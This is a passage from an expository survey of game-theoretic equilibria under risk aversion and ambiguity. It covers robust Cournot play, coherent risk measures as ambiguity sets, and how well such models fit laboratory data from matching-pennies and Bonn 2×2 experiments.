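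The last example is Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Cautious firms allow for their rivals producing more, so they cut their own output. In simulations with four firms and three markets, every firm earned a higher profit, and the profits held up when the rivals' output varied randomly by 20%. Suppose instead that there are two firms, one market and no limits on output, that the price is $\alpha$ minus $\beta$ times total output, and that each unit costs $c$ to produce. The robust equilibrium is then exactly the Nash equilibrium of a market in which the unit cost is $c + \varepsilon\beta$.

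With $\alpha = 100$, $\beta = 1$ and $c = 10$, Nash firms produce 30 units each, sell at a price of 40 and earn 900. Firms with $\varepsilon = 22.5$ produce 22.5 each, sell at 55 and earn 1,012.5, which is half of a monopolist's profit. Their caution has the same effect as a cartel, and the buyers, who are not players in this game, pay a higher price. Above $\varepsilon = 45$, the firms earn less than Nash firms.

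These examples do not show that robustness helps in general. In the inspection game, each player fears the action that hurts them, and the other player takes that action less often in the robust equilibrium than in the mixed Nash equilibrium. If the family waits, the vehicle does slightly worse by slowing down than by driving on. In the two-car game, the drivers' payoffs total 20 in the pure equilibria but only 10 when both drivers have $\delta$ above 3/13. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4 for a joint catch and 2 for a hare, hunting the stag together remains an equilibrium up to $\varepsilon = 1/2$. Above that level, both players hunt hares and their payoffs halve.

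### Risk measures as ambiguity sets

Every coherent risk measure is the lowest mean over a fixed set of distributions, which connects risk aversion to robustness. Gangwani and Sinha use this fact, in a version due to Andrzej Ruszczyński and Alexander Shapiro, to prove that every game in which players apply a coherent measure to random payoffs is a distributionally robust game. The ambiguity set contains every distribution under which no gamble has a mean below its value to the player:

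$$U = \{Q : E_Q[X] \ge \rho(X) \text{ for every } X\}.$$

Risk aversion can be exactly equivalent to robustness against uncertain probabilities. Suppose two states are equally likely and a player maximises the mean payoff minus 0.8 times the average shortfall below the mean. This player ranks all strategies the same way as a risk-neutral player who knows only that the probability of the first state lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and who judges each strategy by its worst-case expected payoff.

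In Gangwani and Sinha's games, players average over everyone's mixing and apply the risk measure only to the randomness in the payoffs. The payoffs in the two-car game are certain, so such drivers overtake with probability 3/13 at every level of $\alpha$. The drivers with $q = 3\alpha/13$ instead apply CVaR to the other car's choice. They also fit the general definition of strategically robust equilibrium if the ambiguity set around $\sigma$ contains the distributions that give each action at most $1/\alpha$ times its probability under $\sigma$. This set changes continuously with $\sigma$, so the existence theorem of Lanzetti and colleagues applies to these drivers too.

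Caution can also cost the cautious player when the risk lies in the payoffs. In a game that Gangwani and Sinha take from earlier work, only the row player's payoffs are uncertain:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0 or 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 0 | −1, 1 |

The two payoffs in the upper left cell are equally likely. If the row player maximises expected payoff, both players choose each action half the time, and the row player averages 0.5. If the row player maximises CVaR at any $\alpha$ up to 0.5, Up looks worse, and the column player must choose Left a third of the time instead of half to keep the row player indifferent. The row player's average payoff falls to 0.17, while the column player still gets 1.5.

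The equivalence also helps in analyzing how hard equilibria are to compute. Because a coherent measure is a worst case over a set of distributions, Gangwani and Sinha can give each player an adversary who picks a distribution from the set. They prove that the equilibria of the original game are the Nash equilibria of the larger game, which has twice as many players. Mazumdar and colleagues had used the same construction for RQE. For CVaR and two measures based on average deviations, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete, so in the worst case it is exactly as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Finding an exact equilibrium is in FIXP, the class of problems whose solutions are fixed points of algebraic formulas, and with three or more players it is as hard as any problem in that class.

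In two-player games, the form of the equilibrium conditions depends on the source of the ambiguity. When the ambiguity is about the opponent, the conditions are linear, so a game with rational payoffs has an equilibrium in rational probabilities (for a rational $\varepsilon$ and the distance $W$ above). When it is about payoffs, the worst-case payoff contains products of three unknowns: the player's strategy, the opponent's strategy and the adversary's distribution. The conditions are then nonlinear, so the equilibrium probabilities may be irrational.

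Gangwani and Sinha also prove that every such game has an approximate equilibrium in which each player mixes evenly over a short list of actions, with repetitions allowed. Checking all short lists takes quasi-polynomial time, slightly more than polynomial. However, the lists are short only for enormous games. For two players with 50 actions each, 500 samples of the payoffs and an error of 0.01, the bound on the list's length is more than ten million entries. They call the scheme impractical and test faster heuristics. In games with 50 actions, 500 to 4,000 samples and payoffs from several distributions, a gradient method found equilibria within an error of 0.01 less than half the time, and random searches through short lists found none.

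### Where the equivalence breaks down

No distribution in the ambiguity set of a coherent risk measure gives weight to an outcome that has probability zero under the original distribution. This is because a risk measure evaluates a random payoff, and a payoff that cannot occur is not part of it. CVaR, for example, multiplies probabilities by up to $1/\alpha$, so an outcome with probability zero still has probability zero.

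Under CVaR, it is therefore never an equilibrium for both cars to stay in lane. Against a car that is certain to stay, even the most risk-averse driver prefers a sure payoff of 20 from overtaking to a sure 5 from staying. For strategically robust drivers with $\delta$ of 3/13 or more, both staying is an equilibrium because the ambiguity set includes the possibility that the other car overtakes, even though neither car does so in equilibrium. If the set were defined by relative entropy instead, it would exclude that possibility and behave like a risk measure.

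A risk-averse player gets the same protection if every action has at least a small probability. Slumbers and colleagues ensure this by putting a floor on the probabilities, and the noise in RQE ensures it automatically. If each driver slips and overtakes at least 1% of the time, very cautious CVaR drivers stay as often as the floor allows. But the protection then depends on how likely the slips are, which the modeller has to choose, just as they choose $\delta$ in a robust equilibrium.

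Some risk criteria, such as the quantile, cannot be written as a worst-case mean over any ambiguity set of distributions. A worst-case mean is concave, so it never penalises diversification, whereas the quantile can, as it did with the two loans.

The rule based on the probability of the best payoff is even further from a worst-case mean, because its preferences can cycle, which is impossible when each lottery is assigned a single number. Prospect theory is not a worst-case mean either, because it sometimes gives more weight to unlikely prizes and can rank a mixture below both its parts. Mean minus variance is also ruled out, because it can decrease when a payoff improves, which cannot happen with a worst-case mean over any set of probabilities.

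### A taste or a belief

When the two formulas give the same result, an observer cannot tell from a single game whether a player dislikes risk or doubts the odds. CVaR drivers with $\alpha = 0.5$ and robust drivers with $\delta = 3/26$ both overtake 11.5% of the time, but they would respond differently to a change in the game. If the prize for overtaking alone rises from 20 to 100, Nash drivers overtake 66% of the time, CVaR drivers half as often (33%), and robust drivers 11.5 percentage points less often (54%).

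A cleaner test replaces the other driver with a machine that the driver knows will overtake exactly 20% of the time. Overtaking has an expected payoff of 6 and staying 4, so a driver who was only unsure about the odds now overtakes. The driver with $\alpha = 0.5$ still stays, because the average payoff over the worst half of outcomes is −8 for overtaking and 3 for staying.

The two readings also lead to different ways of setting the parameter. A taste for avoiding risk belongs to the person and should carry over from one game to the next, while doubt depends on what the person knows and should shrink as evidence accumulates. Suppose drivers estimate $q$ by watching other cars and set $\delta$ at two standard errors of the estimate. The equilibrium $q$ is 0.16 after 100 observations and 0.22, close to the Nash value, after 10,000. Drivers who dislike risk would still overtake 11.5% of the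 time after a million observations. Shrinking doubt also makes it hard to sustain the outcome in which both cars always stay, because drivers who never see anyone overtake would need a reason to keep fearing that more than one car in five will.

Gangwani and Sinha prefer risk measures partly because, they argue, sets defined by a distance between distributions mix a player's preferences with the statistical uncertainty, so one cannot trace a change in behaviour to either. Their own experiment shows how hard the two are to separate. Players face a prisoner's dilemma half the time and one of two other games otherwise, and see only five samples of the payoffs. Over 100 repetitions, players who penalised shortfalls more heavily tended to earn more on fresh samples, but the gain was uneven and their worst results got worse.

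Risk aversion alone could have produced part of this apparent benefit of caution when data are scarce. Against a partner who always cooperates, defecting yields 5 with probability 1/2, cooperating yields 3 with probability 3/4, and both yield 0 otherwise. Defecting has the higher mean, 2.5 against 2.25. But if the penalty weight on shortfalls exceeds 2/7, even a player who knows these odds exactly will cooperate some of the time.

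Real players may be both risk-averse and doubtful, as Loizou assumes for payoffs. In the two-car example, combining risk aversion and doubt gives $q = 3\alpha/13 - \delta$, or 0.065 for $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.05$. An observer who allowed only for risk aversion would infer $\alpha = 0.28$ from this behaviour, and one who allowed only for doubt would infer $\delta = 0.17$. Both estimates would fit the observed frequency perfectly but lead to wrong predictions when the prize changed.

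## What people do in laboratory games

Models that make similar predictions for one game often make different ones when a payoff changes, so experiments are most informative when people play several versions of the same game. In 1995, Jack Ochs ran an experiment with three versions of the heads-or-tails game. The row player won 9, 4 or 1 for matching on heads, depending on the version, and 1 for matching on tails. The column player won 1 for a mismatch. Sixteen subjects played each version for 56 to 64 rounds against randomly changing opponents. In Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses heads half the time whatever the prize for matching on heads, because only that makes the column player indifferent between heads and tails. Ochs's row players chose heads more often when the prize was larger.

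### A large prize

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey explain this pattern by combining noise and risk aversion in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (2002 working paper, published in a journal in 2003). They also use data from McKelvey, Palfrey and Roberto Weber, who had paid eight groups of 12 Caltech students to play similar games. When matching on heads paid 90 cents and every other win paid 10, row players chose heads 64% of the time and column players 23%, compared with 50% and 10% in the Nash equilibrium. When matching on heads paid 40 cents, row players chose heads 55% of the time and column players 33%, compared with 50% and 20% in equilibrium.

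Risk aversion explains the column players' choices. Goeree and colleagues give players the utility function $x^{1-r}$ and estimate $r = 0.43$ from these data. A prize of 90 cents is then worth only 3.5 times as much as 10 cents, so the column player has to choose heads more often to keep the row player willing to mix. In the Nash equilibrium with these utilities, the column player chooses heads 22% of the time for the larger prize and 31% for the smaller, close to the observed figures. The row player's equilibrium probability stays at 50%, because the column player's payoffs are always 0 or 10 and no utility function changes the mixture that makes the column player indifferent.

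A noisy column player chooses heads too often for the row player to be indifferent, which explains why the row player chooses heads more than half the time. A model with noise alone predicts that the row player will respond more strongly to the prize than people do, but the model that combines noise with risk aversion fits the data closely. The combined model also explains why play hardly changed when the experimenters multiplied the row player's payoffs by four. Higher stakes make logit players more accurate, but in the fitted model risk aversion offsets this.

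Ochs's data make $r$ harder to interpret. He paid his subjects in lottery tickets, each of which added the same amount to the chance of winning a fixed prize. Anyone who maximises expected utility should be risk-neutral about such tickets, yet the estimate of $r$ for his data is 0.42. Goeree and colleagues conclude that the tickets failed to make people risk-neutral. Another possibility is that $r$ measures something other than an attitude to money. A version of the model with probability weighting in place of risk aversion fits the data almost as well, although its curve underweights small probabilities, whereas prospect theory assumes that people overweight them.

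### A safe action and a risky one

Goeree and colleagues then designed a game to separate risk aversion from noise. The payoffs are in cents:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| **Down** | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Up and Left are the safe actions. In the Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses Up 53% of the time and the column player chooses Left 47% of the time. Sixty-eight students from the University of Virginia, Caltech and Pasadena City College played ten rounds each, in six sessions. They chose Up 47% of the time and Left 65%, and Left was the more common choice in every session.

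No QRE with risk-neutral players can produce this. Suppose the column player chose Right less than half the time. Down would then have the higher average payoff, so the row player would choose Up less than half the time. But against such a row player, Right has the higher average payoff, so a noisy column player would choose it more than half the time, which contradicts the assumption.

With risk aversion added, the model fits almost perfectly. At the estimates $r = 0.44$ and a noise parameter of 0.15, it gives 47% for Up and 65% for Left. This fit alone is weak evidence, since the model has two free parameters and is fitted to only two frequencies. Better evidence comes from outside the game. The same subjects each made ten choices between a safe and a risky lottery with the payoffs from the table, and the estimate from these choices is $r = 0.31$. The model also comes close to the observed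 play with the lottery estimates. Across the three sets of games, the estimates of $r$ lie between 0.42 and 0.44, but the noise parameter ranges from 0.010 to 0.150, which Goeree and colleagues attribute to differences in payoff scales, subjects and procedures.

The size of the stakes limits where these estimates apply. Holt and Laury (2002), in *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, found that most people are risk-averse when they can win a few dollars, and that their subjects became much more risk-averse when the payoffs were 20 to 90 times as large and paid in cash. Goeree and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to large gains or to any losses. None of their games contains a loss, so their estimates provide little evidence about a driver who risks −50.

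### Twelve games in Bonn

The largest set of data on games like these comes from Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games*. They had 864 students at the University of Bonn play one game each for 200 rounds, in groups of eight with randomly changing opponents. Students earned 1.6 euro cents per point and took home about €24 on average. Six of the twelve games were constant-sum, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to the same total. In pilot games, subjects had reported trying to cooperate, and a constant-sum game leaves nothing to cooperate about. This is one of the six:

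| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 10, 8 | 0, 18 |
| **Down** | 9, 9 | 10, 8 |

Each constant-sum game has a partner. To make the partner of this one, Selten and Chmura added 4 to the row player's payoffs under Right and 4 to the column player's payoffs in the Up row. This leaves every difference between a player's two actions unchanged, so the Nash equilibrium and the logit QRE are the same in both games. Play was not the same:

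| | Up | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, both games | 9% | 91% |
| Observed, constant-sum game | 8% | 69% |
| Observed, partner game | 14% | 56% |

Column players lost very little by departing from Nash in the constant-sum game. Given how the row players behaved, Left earned them an average of 8.92 points and Right 8.79, a difference of 0.2 cents a round. Noise is therefore a natural explanation for the departure. Adding risk aversion makes the Nash prediction less accurate, because Up is the riskier action for the row player. With $r = 0.43$, the column player would have to choose Left 94% of the time for the row player to be willing to choose Up.

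Selten and Chmura compared Nash equilibrium and QRE with three other models. In the first, players respond to a small sample of their opponents' actions, and in the second, to small samples of their own payoffs. In the third, impulse balance equilibrium, players shift towards the action they wish they had chosen, and losses count double. Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, QRE fourth and Nash last. In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 × 2 Games: Comment*, Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011) corrected errors in Selten and Chmura's calculations and found that Nash clearly fits worst and the other four models fit about equally well.

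In *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2 Games: Reply*, Selten, Chmura and Goerg (2011) accepted the corrections but disputed the tie. In their new tests, both sampling models fit significantly better than QRE over all the games. Brunner and colleagues had also found that the other models beat impulse balance once they too include loss aversion. Selten and colleagues replied that this holds for the game with the safe and risky actions but not for the Bonn games, where loss aversion made the Nash and sampling models fit worse and made no significant overall difference to QRE.

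### Thirteen games to within 1%

Mazumdar and colleagues cite the twelve Bonn games and the game with the safe and risky actions as evidence for the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium (RQE). For each game, they found parameters in the computable range that make the equilibrium match average play to within 1%.

The fit shows that the model is flexible but doesn't test its predictions. Each game has two observed frequencies, one per player. Mazumdar and colleagues chose four parameters separately for each game, a noise level $\varepsilon$ and a risk aversion $\tau$ for each player. Across all 13 games, they used 52 parameters to fit 26 frequencies.

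Noise alone often suffices. If each player chooses the action with the higher average payoff more than half the time, given what the other player does, then some pair of logit temperatures reproduces both frequencies exactly. The averages for eight of the twelve Bonn games satisfy this condition. When risk aversion is available as well, infinitely many settings fit. The table shows three that reproduce play in the constant-sum game above exactly, using logit noise and the reverse relative entropy as the adversary's cost, and what each implies for the partner game:

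| Row player: $\varepsilon$, $\tau$ | Column player: $\varepsilon$, $\tau$ | Up in partner game | Left in partner game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98, 0 | 0.16, 0 | 8% | 69% |
| 0.86, 1 | 1.06, 2 | 32% | 67% |
| 0.58, 4 | 1.06, 2 | 40% | 66% |
| *Observed* | | 14% | 56% |

The settings with risk aversion are in the computable range. They correctly predict more Up and less Left in the partner game, a change that logit QRE cannot produce, but they overstate the increase in Up so much that the noise-only setting is closer to the observed play. Some other setting might fit both games, but only because the model would have four parameters to fit four frequencies, so a real test would require a third game.

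The appendix by Mazumdar and colleagues gives two further reasons for caution. The computed strategies varied by about 2% from run to run, which is more than the 1% accuracy of the fit. The appendix also lists the column player's payoff for Up and Left in this game as 10, but the payoff must be 8 for the game to be constant-sum. If the computation used 10, the model matched people's play using payoffs from a different game than the one they played.

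Mazumdar and colleagues need to show only that the computable range is wide enough to include human-like behaviour, not that they can predict it. A good fit in every game supports this weaker claim.

### Predicting games the model has not seen

To test prediction, one would estimate a single set of parameters from some of the games, use it unchanged to forecast play in the others, and compare the errors with those of Nash equilibrium, QRE and a flexible statistical model trained on the same data. The statistical model shows how much of the behaviour is predictable. The partner games in Bonn are well suited to this test because RQE and QRE predict different play in them.

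Nobody seems to have run such a test for RQE. Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, fit the twelve Bonn games with a model that allows correlated actions and a limited gain from disobeying a mediator. It fits much better than logit QRE, but it too has four parameters in a game of this size, fitted to that game's data.

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, criticised earlier work for explaining the data its models were fitted to instead of predicting new data. They compared QRE with models in which players reason only a few steps ahead, testing each on unseen data. A two-parameter model that combines noise with limited reasoning predicted best.

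Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, came closer to testing noise and risk aversion together. They generated 2,416 two-by-two games and recruited 4,900 people online, who played 20 games each without feedback and made 93,460 choices. They scored each model on games held back from the fitting, on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for a neural network trained on the same choices. Nash equilibrium scored 24%. A model that combines noise, a concave utility function and one step of reasoning scored 82%, with the same parameters for every game.

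This supports combining noise with risk aversion, but not RQE itself. The players in the 82% model have incorrect beliefs about each other, whereas an equilibrium requires correct ones, and their risk aversion is ordinary expected utility. Every game type had at least one pure equilibrium, as the two-car game does, so the study leaves out games without one, like those in Bonn. All payoffs were gains. The score rose to 97% when the noise and the depth of reasoning could vary from game to game, because people made more mistakes in games that were harder to think through. A single noise level per player would therefore miss this pattern, and RQE does not specify how the level changes with the game.

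### Risk aversion, doubt and generosity

The observed frequencies fit other explanations besides risk aversion and noise. One is that players doubt their opponents, as in a strategically robust equilibrium. Suppose that each player allows for the other's probability to be up to 12 percentage points higher or lower than in equilibrium, a value that suits the heads-or-tails games. Each cell gives the row player's probability of heads or Up, then the column player's probability of heads or Left:

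| Game | Nash | Nash, $r = 0.43$ | Robust, $\delta = 0.12$ | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prize of 90 | 50%, 10% | 50%, 22% | 62%, 22% | 64%, 23% |
| Prize of 40 | 50%, 20% | 50%, 31% | 62%, 32% | 55%, 33% |
| Safe and risky | 53%, 47% | 38%, 62% | 41%, 59% | 47%, 65% |
| Bonn, constant-sum | 9%, 91% | 11%, 94% | 9%, 91% | 8%, 69% |
| Bonn, partner | 9%, 91% | 12%, 91% | 21%, 79% | 14%, 56% |

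In the first three games, doubt does at least as well as risk aversion with a single parameter and no noise. Doubt also implies that multiplying a player's payoffs by four changes nothing, which is roughly what McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber observed.

Slight generosity, instead of noise, can explain the choices in the heads-or-tails games. If the column player values each cent the row player earns as much as a twentieth of a cent of their own, they are indifferent when the row player chooses heads 63% of the time for a prize of 90 and 54% for a prize of 40. The observed figures are 64% and 55%. A slightly generous column player and a risk-averse row player, neither of whom made mistakes, would therefore produce nearly the same four frequencies as the fitted model.

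In the constant-sum games, robustness has no effect because Nash equilibria and security strategies coincide, and generosity has none because one player's gain is always the other's loss. Risk aversion shifts the column player's predicted play in the opposite direction to what was observed. The 69% in the fourth row must therefore come from noise or another departure from exact best responses.

The actions people choose are not enough to separate risk aversion from doubt. In *Attitudes to Ambiguity in One-Shot Normal-Form Games* (2011), Asen Ivanov also asked subjects for their beliefs about their opponents and measured their attitudes to risk separately. A subject whose actions are more cautious than these beliefs and risk attitudes imply is averse to ambiguity. About a fifth of the subjects were averse to ambiguity, nearly half were neutral, and about a third chose as if they liked it.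 Most subjects were averse to risk. If these results are typical, the robust model above fits well partly by coincidence, and risk aversion explains more of people's choices than that fit suggests.

Evan Calford, in *Uncertainty Aversion in Game Theory* (2020), points out that ordinary game experiments confound risk and ambiguity because experimenters don't observe the players' utilities. His design separates the two, and separates players' own preferences from their beliefs about their opponents' preferences. Both preferences and beliefs affected players' choices. These effects matter for every model with a mixed equilibrium, in which one player's frequencies depend on the other player's attitudes.

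### The probability of winning

Experiments with lotteries give some support to criteria based only on probabilities. Suppose that a gamble pays 80, 40, 0, −25 or −70 with equal chances, and you may add 15 to one of these amounts. Adding it to the 0 raises the chance of coming out ahead from 40% to 60%. Adding it to the −70 reduces the worst loss, which a risk-averse person would prefer. In *It Is Whether You Win or Lose* (2005), John Payne gave people such choices and found that they often preferred the change that raised their overall chance of winning, contrary to cumulative prospect theory. In *An Overall Probability of Winning Heuristic for Complex Risky Decisions* (2014), Vinod Venkatraman, Payne and Scott Huettel found the same tendency in three studies, based partly on records of where people looked. The tendency varied with the person and the situation.

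These findings do not directly support stochastic superiority equilibrium. Participants were trying to end up above zero, a fixed target, rather than comparing an action with their other actions. The lottery experiments also used gambles with several outcomes, where a shortcut saves effort, whereas each action in a two-by-two game has only two outcomes.

### Experience

In *Neoclassical Theory versus Prospect Theory* (2004), John List questioned whether prospect theory describes people with trading experience. He studied more than 375 people at a market for sports collectibles, giving them an everyday item, such as a mug, and offering to exchange it for another of similar value, such as a chocolate bar. Loss aversion implies that people will tend to keep what they have. Inexperienced consumers did, but people with a lot of trading experience behaved largely as standard theory predicts.

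A defender of prospect theory for one-shot games can answer that the players in these games resemble the inexperienced consumers in List's experiment. A company launching its only product, or a driver in an unfamiliar situation, has had no chance to learn. The experiment also tested loss aversion in trades that involved no gamble. It did not test probability weighting, which by itself halves the rate of overtaking in the two-car game.

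The answer has two weaknesses. First, List's experienced traders had learned by dealing in collectibles, and what they learned carried over to mugs and chocolate, so a player who is new to a game may already have relevant experience. Second, players in a prospect-theory equilibrium judge gambles with biases but know exactly how often others choose each action. People who have never played a game have no obvious way to know this, and the one-shot players studied by Zhu and colleagues behaved more as if they had thought a single step ahead. Repeated play can teach players these frequencies, but if List's result extends to games, repeated play may also weaken the biases that distinguish the equilibrium from Nash's.
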